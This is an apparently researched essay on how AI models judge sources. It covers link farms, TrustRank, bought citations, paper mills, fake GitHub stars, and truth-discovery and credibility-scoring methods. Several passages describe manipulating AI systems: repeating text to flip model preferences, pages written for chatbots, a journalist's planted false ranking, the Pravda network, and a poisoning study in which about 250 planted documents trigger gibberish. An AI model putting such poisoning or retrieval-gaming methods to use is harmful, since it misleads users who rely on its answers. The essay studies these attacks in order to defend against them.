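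In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers with the same meaning, attributed each version to a different real outlet or journal, and asked which was better. In some tests they replaced the name with a credential. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, the largest number h such that the journal has published h papers in the past five years with at least h citations each. Follower counts had a less consistent effect, with some models favouring the larger number and others the smaller. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave its founding year or the number of years since.

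The two studies may have reached conflicting results on followers because they used different models and questions. Schuster and colleagues asked which of two facts was correct, while Khan and colleagues asked which story met higher journalistic standards, and a large following is not obviously a sign of such standards.

Fame alone does not explain which names models favour. Khan and colleagues counted how often the names of news outlets occur near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten bodies of pretraining text. Fox News had a high count but the models ranked it low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. The rankings probably depend on how the training text describes an outlet as well as how often the outlet appears, though the researchers did not test this.

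### Repeating a weak source

Repetition can overturn these preferences. Schuster and colleagues gave models one claim from a government source and a conflicting claim from social media. The models normally favoured the government claim. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference (percentage points) | Claim the models favoured |
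|---|---|---|
| The table appears twice, under two different accounts | 33.9 | Social media |
| The table appears twice, under the same account | 30.0 | Social media |
| The table appears once, with both accounts named above it | 6.2 | Government |

The models shifted a lot when one account posted the same table again, which adds no evidence. They shifted only a little when two accounts supported a single copy of the table, even though a second, independent account does add some evidence. They seem to have responded to the amount of text rather than the number of accounts. People have a similar weakness, known as the illusory truth effect, and tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before.

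The researchers also told the models to assess each source's credibility and to disregard simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training worked better in one small model.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. A newer model that reasons before it answers might detect that two tables are identical. The repeated tables were exact copies, which a program could easily remove. On the web, a network of sites can publish the same claim in different words, and a duplicate filter may miss it.

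### When a worse item wins

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), by Song, Park and colleagues, tested whether models' preferences among sources override differences in quality as well as settling ties. Twelve models, acting as search agents, handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers, using results from real web searches. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position, and labelled each source as preferred, dispreferred or neutral for each model.

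They then looked at pairs in which one result met all the requirements that the other did and one more. Among the cases in which the agent picked exactly one of the two, it picked the worse result this often (medians):

- 68% when the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from a dispreferred source
- 19% when both came from neutral sources
- 2% when the worse result came from a dispreferred source and the better one from a preferred source

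Some of this contrast is built into the method. Song and colleagues labelled the sources based on the agents' choices in the same searches, so a site whose pages were better in some way that the judge missed, such as a hotel site with fuller descriptions, would also have counted as "preferred".

The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment by keeping each result's title and text and swapping only the displayed sources. Models chose the same scholarly result more often under a preferred source than under a disfavoured one, with a difference of 9 to 21 percentage points depending on the model. For products, the difference was 19 to 65 points. The source name alone therefore affected the models' choices, though for papers the effect was a good deal smaller than the 68% figure might suggest.

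Fame alone did not determine which sites the models favoured. All 12 models favoured Walmart but only two favoured Target, and ten favoured Booking.com while six avoided Expedia.

Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. They invented pairs of shops and trained three models on 5,000 comparisons in which the better product carried one shop's name 80% of the time. Afterwards, when the two products were equally good, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models chose each about equally often. The training rewarded only the choice of the better product, but the models learned to use the shop's name as an easy clue to it. If developers train on agents' past choices, a source that is often chosen could gain an advantage in this way, much as a famous paper could in the citation loop.

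### When a source preference is reasonable

A model can reasonably prefer a source with a better record on the kind of question at hand, provided good evidence can still overturn that preference. Suppose that source A is right 90% of the time and source B 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The odds that A is right are (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6, a probability of about 86%, so a model that knew nothing else should side with A. If B then provides an original record that is ten times as likely to exist if B is right than if A is right, the odds for A fall to 0.6, a probability of about 38%, and the model should switch to B despite A's better record.

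By this standard, some of the observed preferences look sensible. A civil registry probably does have better information about a date of birth than an anonymous account, and Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good. They add that lobbyists can capture an institution, and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official view. The models' preferences in Khan and colleagues' study also varied by subject. When choosing papers for a seminar, the models picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics but only 19% of the time for computer vision.

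Preferences based on audience size are harder to defend. Circulation, follower counts and the h5-index, which is a citation count for a whole journal, all measure attention. In the social science replication studies, citation counts were at best a weak guide to which findings would replicate, so the models' consistency about the h5-index does not mean they use it well.

If a model falls back on the source only because the text leaves something out, supplying the missing fact should remove the preference. In Song and colleagues' product searches, many listings gave no price, and agents sometimes assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap. The researchers therefore added the same suitable price to both listings in each pair. Before the change, five models chose the preferred shop 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the price lowered the rate for all five, by 28 percentage points for one model but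 by only 3 to 7 points for three others. For those three, the missing price explained little of the preference, although the listings may still have lacked other details.

Telling a model to be fair seems to work less well than hiding the names of sources. Khan and colleagues had models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports of 3,855 news events and instructed them not to favour any outlet. The models' choices hardly changed, and in some cases became more skewed. Hiding the outlets' names had a much larger effect, but it also removes any useful information the names carry.

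## How links, citations and stars are faked

Sellers charge by the star or the citation, and a link costs little more than the website that hosts it. Fake stars, citations and links differ in price, in how much each one changes a score, and in how long they last before someone removes them.

### The arithmetic of a link farm

The simplest link farm has one target page and a number of helper pages that exist only to raise the target's PageRank. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) shows that the target's PageRank is highest when every helper links only to the target and the target links back to the helpers.

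The gain follows from the PageRank formula, with N and d as defined earlier. Let T be the target's score and k the number of helpers. Each helper's score h is its share of the random jumps plus an equal part of what the target passes back:

h = (1 − d)/N + dT/k

The target has its own share of the jumps, plus what the k helpers pass on, plus anything from outside. If λ is the total score that outside pages send along their links to the target, before damping, then

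T = (1 − d)/N + dkh + dλ

Putting the first equation into the second and solving for T gives

T = [dλ + (1 − d)(dk + 1)/N] / (1 − d²)

With d = 0.85, a million pages, 1,000 helpers and no outside links, T is about 460/N. The average page scores 1/N, so the target scores about 460 times the average. This multiple doesn't depend on N, so the same 1,000 helpers would produce it on a much larger web. If the target linked nowhere, instead of back to the helpers, it would score only about 128 times the average.

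A link from a real site raises a target's score far more than a helper does. If a page with 1,000 times the average score has ten links and one of them points to the target, it sends the target 100 times the average score, which has the same effect as adding 667 helpers. Farms can also raise their scores by cooperating. If two farms, each with 1,000 helpers, link their targets to each other instead of back to the helpers, both targets rise from 460 to 851 times the average. The total score of all the pages involved stays the same, but less of it goes to the helpers.

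A crawler that scores whole sites is more expensive to fool, because a thousand pages on one site count only once. At roughly $10 a year for a domain name, a thousand helper sites would cost about $10,000 a year. Link farms also do little to raise harmonic centrality, the score Common Crawl uses. Each helper site adds 1 to the target's score, so a thousand of them add 1,000. In a graph of a million sites that can all reach a central site within three clicks, one link from the central site would put an otherwise unlinked target within four clicks of them all and add about 250,000 to its score. This supports Burns's point that one link from the core of the web can be worth more than dozens from isolated sites.

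### TrustRank

One defence is to stop giving every page a share of the random jumps. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a version of PageRank that starts from sites a person has checked:

1. The program looks for sites from which a surfer can reach many others, by running PageRank with all the links reversed.
2. A person inspects the top candidates and keeps the good ones as seeds.
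3. The program runs PageRank again, but the random jumps now land only on the seeds. Trust flows outward along links, and each site divides what it has among the sites it links to.

A farm with no links from the trusted part of the web scores zero, whatever its size. In the formula for T, the term with k disappears and leaves dλ/(1 − d²), where λ is now the trust that comes in from outside. The farm can still amplify that trust by passing it back and forth between the target and its helpers. With d = 0.85, this loop turns each unit of incoming trust into about 3.1 units, compared with 0.85 for a page that gets nothing back.

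Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites from the 2003 index of AltaVista, then a large search engine. They examined 1,250 candidate sites and kept only 178, because they also required each site to be run by an identifiable institution, such as a university or company. They then sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score, and one of the researchers judged a sample from every group. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth groups. When they sorted by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

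The advantage shrinks further down the ranking. A cut-off after the tenth TrustRank group kept 55% of the good sites in the sample. It must also have kept about 41% of the spam sites, since 86% of the sites kept were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. Good sites were therefore only about 1.35 times as likely as spam sites to be kept. TrustRank seems useful for picking a small set of safe sites but not very useful for judging the rest of the web.

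A score that passes trust along links gives no information about a site that nobody links to, and more than a third of the sites in one search index had no inbound links. A careful local archive without links gets the same score as a link farm that no outside site links to. Spammers can also gain trust by posting links on unmoderated message boards, or by setting up a "honey pot", a useful page that attracts honest links and passes its score on to spam. In 2005 the main search engines agreed to ignore links with a "nofollow" label, which forums can attach to any link a visitor posts. This blocks message-board spam from raising scores where forums use the label, but it doesn't stop honey pots.

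The choice of seeds also introduces bias. *Topical TrustRank* points out that trust favours the topics with the most seeds, and proposes computing it separately for each topic. The person who checked the seeds was looking for spam, not false statements, so a company's site can pass and still make misleading claims about its products.

### Citations for sale

Academic citations can be bought for a few dollars each. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues invented a researcher at a fictional university, used ChatGPT to write 20 papers on fake news under his name, and uploaded them to three servers that host papers without peer review. The papers cited only one another and some nonexistent papers. Google Scholar indexed even the nonexistent papers and credited the researcher with 380 citations, making him the 36th most cited person in its "Fake News" category.

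The number of citations in a ring like this grows quickly with its size, because n papers that all cite one another produce n(n − 1) citations. Twenty papers produce 380, and forty would produce 1,560. One of the servers deleted the account after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept the citations.

Ibrahim and colleagues then bought 50 citations for the fictional author. They paid $300 to a company that advertised a citation "booster" and also offered 100 citations for $500. They sent the company ten of the fictional author's papers, and within 40 days five newly published papers had supplied all 50 citations. Four of those five papers appeared in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. Two didn't cite any of their listed references in the text.

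In *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012) added 774 citations to 129 papers in Google Scholar by putting six fake documents on a university website. Stricter indexes, such as Scopus, which selects the journals it covers, are harder to manipulate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the peak-year citations of five researchers with suspicious profiles were 96% lower in Scopus than in Google Scholar, compared with 43% lower for similar researchers. None of these experiments tested Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, which many AI research assistants rely on.

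If such an index did count the bought citations, they would matter most for unknown papers. Each of the ten papers gained about five citations for $30. In the ranking formula used earlier, which adds w · log₁₀(1 + citations) to a paper's relevance, five citations add 22% of the bonus that 3,000 citations add. They would also get a paper past a filter that removes uncited work. The low threshold makes such a filter fair to small fields, but it also means that a single $6 citation would be enough to pass.

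To find researchers who buy citations, Ibrahim and colleagues propose the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. They multiply it by the share of the researcher's citations that come from those papers. For example, if a researcher has a c²-index of 40 and those 40 papers supply 10% of their citations, the score is 40 × 0.10 = 4. No Nobel laureate in their data scored above 2, although some had a c²-index over 40. Four researchers involved in public scandals over citations or publishing all scored above 5, as did several hundred others.

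The index detects large purchases of citations better than small ones. A researcher with 1,000 ordinary citations who bought the same package of 50 would have a c²-index of about 5, and the purchased citations would be about 5% of the total. The score would be roughly 0.24, too low to attract attention. A high score doesn't prove cheating, since the founder of a small field may have many works that people cite together.

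### Paper mills and helpful editors

Paper mills produce papers in bulk, and citations can be placed in them. *Fake publications in biomedical science* reports more than 1,000 agencies that openly offer to produce papers, at $1,000 to $25,000 each. Mills may also supply each other with citations. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices*, a German review, cites an analysis of 416 papers retracted in 2022. More than 90% came from three mills, which cited one another over 40% of the time.

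Some journal editors help with the fraud. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. They tested whether each of 18,329 editors had accepted more articles that were later retracted than would be expected by chance, given each year's retraction rate. They ran the same test on articles with comments on PubPeer, a site where readers report problems, and looked for editors who often handled each other's submissions.

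The 45 flagged editors made up 0.25% of the total but had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of its 702 retracted ones. The journal retracted about 5.9% of the articles they handled, compared with 0.18% of those handled by other editors. This gap is partly due to the selection method, since a high retraction count was one of the grounds for flagging an editor. A journal that suspects an editor may also check all of that editor's articles and find problems it would otherwise have missed. But 25 of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted, which is hard to explain by chance.

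In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe such editors as abusing their authority to collude with authors. The researchers also followed a broker that lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. The broker can change the list when an index such as Scopus drops a journal. The researchers conclude that fraudulent papers are multiplying far faster than legitimate ones.

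Text classifiers can screen large numbers of papers for paper-mill work, though their counts need careful interpretation. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model classified 91% of test papers correctly and flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers as similar to paper-mill work.

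The true share of fake papers is probably lower than the share flagged. If the model were right 91% of the time for both genuine and fake papers, it would wrongly flag 9% of the genuine ones, and the observed total would imply that only about 1% of all the papers are fake. But Scancar and colleagues set the model to avoid false alarms. If it wrongly flags 4% of genuine papers and catches 86% of fake ones, the same total implies that about 7% are fake. The researchers describe the flags as a statistical screen, not as findings of misconduct.

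The share of flagged papers also rose over time in the top 10% of journals by impact factor. A research assistant that relies on journal prestige would therefore still use some of these papers.

### Fake stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes sellers who charged between $0.10 and $2.00 for a star on GitHub, the main site for sharing software code. Some promised delivery within hours.

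The researchers built a detector called StarScout and ran it on 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project, does almost nothing else and then becomes inactive. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that act together on at least ten projects, with each project getting 25 or more stars from the group within 30 days. Sellers can disguise individual accounts, but having to deliver the stars on time still creates the second pattern.

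StarScout found about 6 million suspicious stars. Some went to popular projects that had probably not paid for them, because fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. To exclude these projects, He and colleagues counted a project as having run a campaign only if it received at least 50 fake stars in a single month, those made up more than half of its stars that month, and more than 10% of all its stars were fake. That left 18,617 projects. At the peak, in July 2024, one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

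No one can check directly whether a given star is fake, so the evidence for the detector is indirect. The detector found 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably meant to trick people into installing malware. Among the flagged projects still online, spam and phishing were the most common type, followed by projects related to AI. The detector ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, so it would miss small purchases.

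Buying stars doesn't seem to bring a project lasting attention. In a statistical model of later growth, 1% more fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer after that. The association for real stars was about five times as strong and stayed positive. People who buy stars may also run worse projects, so the purchase may not have caused the later decline.

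Fake stars may have even less effect on training data. Reflection used stars to choose among identical copies of a code file, so a fake star changes which copy is kept but not what the model is trained on. A minimum star count would be easier to exploit, but it doesn't appear to improve models much. In *SantaCoder* (2023), Ben Allal, Li and colleagues trained a code model only on projects with at least five stars, and it did worse than models trained on less selective data. Most of the projects in fake-star campaigns were also active for less than ten days, so many would be gone before a developer copied GitHub.

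### Pages written for chatbots

A web page can influence a chatbot's answer without any faked popularity, as long as it appears in the chatbot's search results. Marketers call getting into such answers generative engine optimisation. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) tested it in *GEO*, using a system that fetched the top five Google results for a question and had a language model answer from them. They rewrote one of the five pages in different ways and measured how much of the answer then drew on it, giving more weight to text near the start of the answer.

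Adding quotations, statistics or references to sources raised a page's visibility by up to about 40%. Stuffing a page with keywords, an old trick for ordinary search engines, had little or no effect. The lowest-ranked pages gained most, and in one test the top-ranked page became less visible. The measure doesn't account for whether an added statistic is true, and nothing in the results suggests that the model checked. Honest writers can use these techniques too, and a page with references may well deserve more attention.

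In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that getting AI tools to repeat a false claim can take little effort. He spent about 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship he had made up. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Google told the BBC its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam and that it was working to address attempts to game its AI. OpenAI said it acts against covert efforts to influence its tools.

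Google's figure may be accurate, but it offers little reassurance here because it describes search results in general, and Germain had picked a question that no other page answered. Any search engine would have rated his page relevant. The test is much weaker evidence about questions with many good sources, where a planted page has to compete.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, consists of about 150 websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people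 visit the sites, so some researchers suspect they are intended mainly for machines.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. Some of the answers that debunked a claim still cited the network's pages.

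Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, where about 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to Pravda sites, and most of those warned that the claim was unverified or disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers on narrow topics that reputable outlets had hardly covered. They call these gaps in coverage data voids and think they explain the references better than deliberate "grooming" of the models does.

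The two results can be reconciled, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already pushing and worded a third of its prompts as someone trying to produce disinformation would. That is a reasonable stress test, but ordinary users would not encounter false claims at the same 33.5% rate. Even if data voids explain the results, the network can still do harm, because someone who publishes thousands of articles a day can fill a gap before any reporter or fact-checker does. On the evidence so far, I expect the network to matter for new and obscure claims but rarely for well-covered ones.

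Neither study shows that the articles changed what a model learned in training. The chatbots could search the web, and a link to a Pravda page in an answer suggests that the chatbot found the page that way. In training, 3.6 million articles would be about 0.0015% of the 245 billion pages that Reflection started from, and many are near-copies that a duplicate filter could remove.

A small share of the training text can still affect a model if no other text competes with it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. The phrase appeared nowhere else in the training text, much as no other page mentioned Germain's championship. Changing a model's answers about a well-documented war would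 presumably take far more documents.

### Costs and gains compared

The table compares the forgeries. The costs are approximate, and the last two columns give the most plausible gain, because few studies have measured the gain in a working AI system.

| Forgery | Cost | What can expose it | Gain in training | Gain in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link farm | About $10 a year per site | Few links from trusted sites | More of the site's pages in the crawl | A higher rank if the engine uses raw link scores |
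| Bought citations | $5 to $6 each | Many references to one author, often unused in the text | A few more mentions of the paper | A boost for little-cited papers |
| Paper-mill article | $1,000 to $25,000 | Reused phrases and images, a suspect editor | A false finding among real ones | A citable source until its retraction, and often after |
| GitHub stars | $0.10 to $2 each | Accounts that act in step | Entry past a minimum star count | A higher place in lists sorted by stars |
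| Page aimed at chatbots | Under an hour's work | No independent source for the claim | Very little, unless the topic is obscure | Possibly the whole answer, within a day |

Detection is easiest where forgers have to work in bulk. A program can find the pattern left by a thousand helper sites or 50 synchronised accounts if it has access to the whole graph. GitHub publishes enough data for outsiders to search for such patterns. Google Scholar doesn't list a paper's references, so outsiders have to reconstruct them from the lists of papers that cite each work. A single planted page leaves no such pattern, and to detect it a system would have to trace every version of the claim back to one author.

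A forger who targets training data has to get past deduplication and quality filters and then wait months for a new model, without knowing whether the text had any effect. A forger who targets retrieval can check the chatbot's answer the next morning and revise the page, which probably makes retrieval the more attractive target. Retrieval is also easier to repair, because a search company can drop a page as soon as someone reports it. A developer who finds a false claim in a trained model has to correct it with further training or wait for the next version.

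## Measuring reliability more directly

Stars, citations and links don't depend on a source's content, so a forger can buy them without changing a word of it. Prediction markets do take content into account, but they require people to study each finding. Other methods compare claims across sources, learn from experts' ratings of websites, or analyze how later papers discuss a finding. These methods come closer to measuring reliability than counts of attention do, though shared errors and patient forgers can also distort their results.

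### Estimating trust and truth together

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes a Google search for the height of Mount Everest. The top results included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The most common figure was 29,035, but the survey treats 29,029, from Wikipedia, as correct. A majority vote would pick the wrong figure here because it gives every source the same weight.

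Truth discovery methods estimate each source's reliability from the conflicting data that sources provide. They go back at least to *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007). *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) found a surprising amount of inconsistency among websites with stock and flight information, where one would expect clean data.

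The methods assume that reliable sources give true answers more often, and that an answer is more likely to be true if reliable sources give it. Since neither the truth nor the reliability is known, a program estimates them in turn:

1. It gives every source the same starting trust, such as 80%.
2. For each question, it works out how probable each answer is, given the trust in the sources behind it.
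3. It resets each source's trust to the average probability of that source's answers.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives a formula for the probability that each answer is correct. A source with trust A contributes a factor of nA/(1 − A) to the answer it gives, where n is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. For each answer, the program multiplies the factors of all the sources that give it, then divides this product by the sum of the products for all possible answers. An answer that no source gives has a product of 1.

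Suppose three websites list the years in which four bridges opened, and site A happens to be right about all of them.

| Bridge | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1901 | 1901 | 1910 |
| Second | 1924 | 1942 | 1924 |
| Third | 1930 | 1930 | 1938 |
| Fourth | 1955 | 1956 | 1965 |

Voting produces a majority answer for the first three bridges and a tie for the fourth. With n = 10 and a starting trust of 80%, each site has a factor of 40. For the first bridge, 1901 scores 40 × 40 = 1,600, 1910 scores 40, and the nine years that no site gives score 1 each, so 1901 has a probability of 1,600/1,649, or 97%. For the fourth bridge, each site's answer has a probability of 31%. Site A's new trust is the average of 97%, 97%, 97% and 31%, which is 81%. B's trust falls to 57% because it was outvoted on one bridge, and C's falls to 33% because it was outvoted on two.

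| Round | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C | Probability of A's date for the fourth bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 2 | 81% | 57% | 33% | 61% |
| 3 | 87% | 55% | 25% | 73% |
| 4 | 90% | 54% | 24% | 80% |
| 5 | 93% | 53% | 24% | 85% |

With more rounds, the trust scores approach the sites' true accuracies of 100%, 50% and 25%. But the program also comes to rate A's date for the fourth bridge as almost certain, even though no other site supports it, because other sites agree with A about three other bridges. That rating is far too high for so few claims. Real systems use many more claims per source where they can.

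### When sources copy

Suppose that a fourth site, D, copies all of C's dates. In a plain vote, the first and third bridges would be tied. Truth discovery does worse, because C's dates win for all four bridges. After two rounds, the program assigns 97% trust to C, the least accurate of the original three sites, and to its copy D, but only 27% to A and 2% to B.

Shared mistakes can reveal the copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources will often agree on the truth but seldom on the same error. If sources err 20% of the time and copiers copy 80% of their answers, the model that Dong and colleagues use gives a likelihood ratio in favour of copying of 1.2 for a shared correct answer, about 40 for a shared error, and 0.2 for a disagreement. Sites C and D share one correct date and three errors, which raises a 20% prior chance of copying to near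 certainty. A and B share two correct dates and differ on two, which lowers the same prior to about 1%.

The program then counts D as a fifth of a vote, because D may have found 20% of its answers independently. The dates from A and B win again for the first and third bridges, and A's date leads for the fourth bridge from the second round onward.

In practice the program isn't told which answers are errors, so it also has to alternate between estimating which sources copied and which answers are true. It has to allow for copying starting in the first round. Otherwise a much-copied error wins the first vote, and the copiers then appear to share only correct answers.

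Dong and colleagues tested the method on lists of authors for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores. They checked 100 of the books against their covers. Voting got 71% of the author lists right, estimating how trustworthy each store was but ignoring copying got 79%, and accounting for both got 87%. A vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most got 58%, so being copied, which is a form of popularity, was a poor sign of accuracy here.

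Forgers can also evade copy detection by copying only some of their answers. In a simulation with 25 other sources, 1,000 forgers who copied everything from one leader could not change a single fact. But six could change one when they copied half of their answers and made up the rest, which made them look independent. A good record made a single lie even easier to plant, since four forgers were enough if the leader was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of its answers. Changing five facts this way took more than 700 forgers.

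The other drawback is that copy detection is slow, because the program has to compare sources in pairs. On the bookstore data, adding it raised the running time from about one second to three minutes. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that it can make truth finding 10 to 100 times slower, and they look for faster methods. Five million websites would form more than 12 trillion pairs. Removing near-identical pages first would catch the crudest copies with little computation.

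### A few checked answers

Truth discovery is circular because it rates sources by how much they agree with each other, then uses those ratings to decide which claims are true. If most sources make the same mistake for the same reason, the method rates them as more reliable, even if none of them copied from another.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows this with 13 AI agents built on five base models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the six agents built on one weak model were right 43% to 49% of the time, while four agents built on a stronger model were right 76% to 83% of the time. The classical methods did worse than a simple majority vote. They rated the weak group as the most reliable because it was the largest and its members agreed.

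Berti-Equille's method discounts agents that share a base model or agree unusually often, so that each group counts as roughly one vote. It answered 71.6% of 160 questions correctly, compared with 62.4% for majority voting. On 10,000 questions the gap was smaller, at 70.7% to 67.4%. The discount helps when the largest group is weaker than the other agents and hurts when that group is the strongest. She found no statistic that could distinguish these cases without some known answers.

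Using 20 labelled questions to pick the single best agent beat every method of combining the agents' answers on three tests, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. This is plausible because the agents differed so much in accuracy. An agent that is right 80% of the time will get about 16 of 20 questions right, and one that is right 45% of the time will get about 9. Telling apart two sources with accuracies of 80% and 75% would take hundreds of questions.

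*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) notes that public data sets with complete, known answers are very hard to obtain. Checking even 20 claims from every site on the web would be impossible, but a developer could check that many from each of the few thousand sites a chatbot cites most. This would probably be a better use of effort than refining the voting formula.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied truth discovery to the web. Sixteen extraction programs had collected 2.8 billion simple facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than two billion pages. The programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so a site could look unreliable only because a program had misread it.

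The researchers therefore estimated the reliability of both the extraction programs and the sites. In their worked example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Together, five extraction programs of varying quality report each answer 12 times. Once the model discounts the poor programs, it recovers what the pages state and gives "USA" a probability of 99.5%. A site's score is the average probability that its facts are true, with less weight on facts that the site may not contain.

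The method could score 5.6 million websites. The researchers compared the scores with PageRank for a random 2,000 of them and called the two "almost orthogonal", meaning that one is almost no help in predicting the other. They show this in a plot but give no correlation coefficient. If the trust scores are a fair measure of factual accuracy, a high PageRank is almost no evidence of this kind of reliability, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

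They also checked ten facts by hand from each of 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial or off topic or because of extraction errors, and none failed because its facts were false. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score.

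The hand check included no low-scoring sites for comparison, so it doesn't show how well the score separates good sites from bad. The figure of 20 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many sites of any kind have a PageRank above 0.5. The gossip sites are a useful contrast, but the researchers chose them because they expected a low score.

The narrow range of facts is a more serious limit. A program can extract a date of birth far more easily than an argument about monetary policy, and 74% of the pages yielded fewer than five facts. A site that lists film casts accurately could earn a high score and still give dangerous medical advice. A forger could also fill a site with easy facts copied from an encyclopedia to raise its score. Dong and colleagues suggest giving trivial and off-topic facts less weight, and acknowledge that detecting copies among billions of sources remains unsolved.

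To test the system, the researchers treated Freebase, a large public database of facts, as correct. If Freebase listed a different value, they counted the site's claim as false. A site with correct information would therefore have been marked wrong if Freebase was out of date. The researchers respond to such objections by offering the score only as an extra signal to use alongside PageRank. The score doesn't penalise a site for having few facts if those facts are correct, which makes it fairer to small sites than a link count.

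### Learning from rated websites

Another approach trains a model on sites that people have already rated to predict the ratings of other sites. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a data set for this from Common Crawl's archive. The three monthly snapshots they analysed, from October to December 2024, each contain 45 to 51 million sites, more than a billion links and the text of some of the pages.

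They trained models on two sets of labels. One scores 11,520 news sites from 0 to 1, and the other classes about 660,000 sites as credible or not credible. The text models turn a site's pages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. The link models are graph neural networks, which describe each site using the sites it is linked with and those sites' neighbours.

The table gives the best result of each kind for December 2024. The error is the average distance from the experts' score, so lower is better.

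| Information used | Error on news scores | Correct on credible or not |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same guess for every site) | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| Site's address, judged by GPT-5-mini | 0.162 | 52.8% |
| Links | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Text and links | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Text and links over several months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

For news sites, adding links to the text reduces the error by only about 6%. In the other task, links add nearly 11 percentage points. That task is mostly about detecting fraud, because about 650,000 of its labels come from lists of phishing sites and their legitimate counterparts, and fewer than 5,000 come from lists about misinformation. This fits the earlier evidence that links are better for identifying the worst sites than for ranking the rest.

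Link patterns also go out of date quickly. Only 19% of the links appeared in all three snapshots. When Kondrup and colleagues trained a model on October's links alone and tested it on November's, its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 47.5%. The accuracy of a model that also used text barely changed, from 81.4% to 81.2%.

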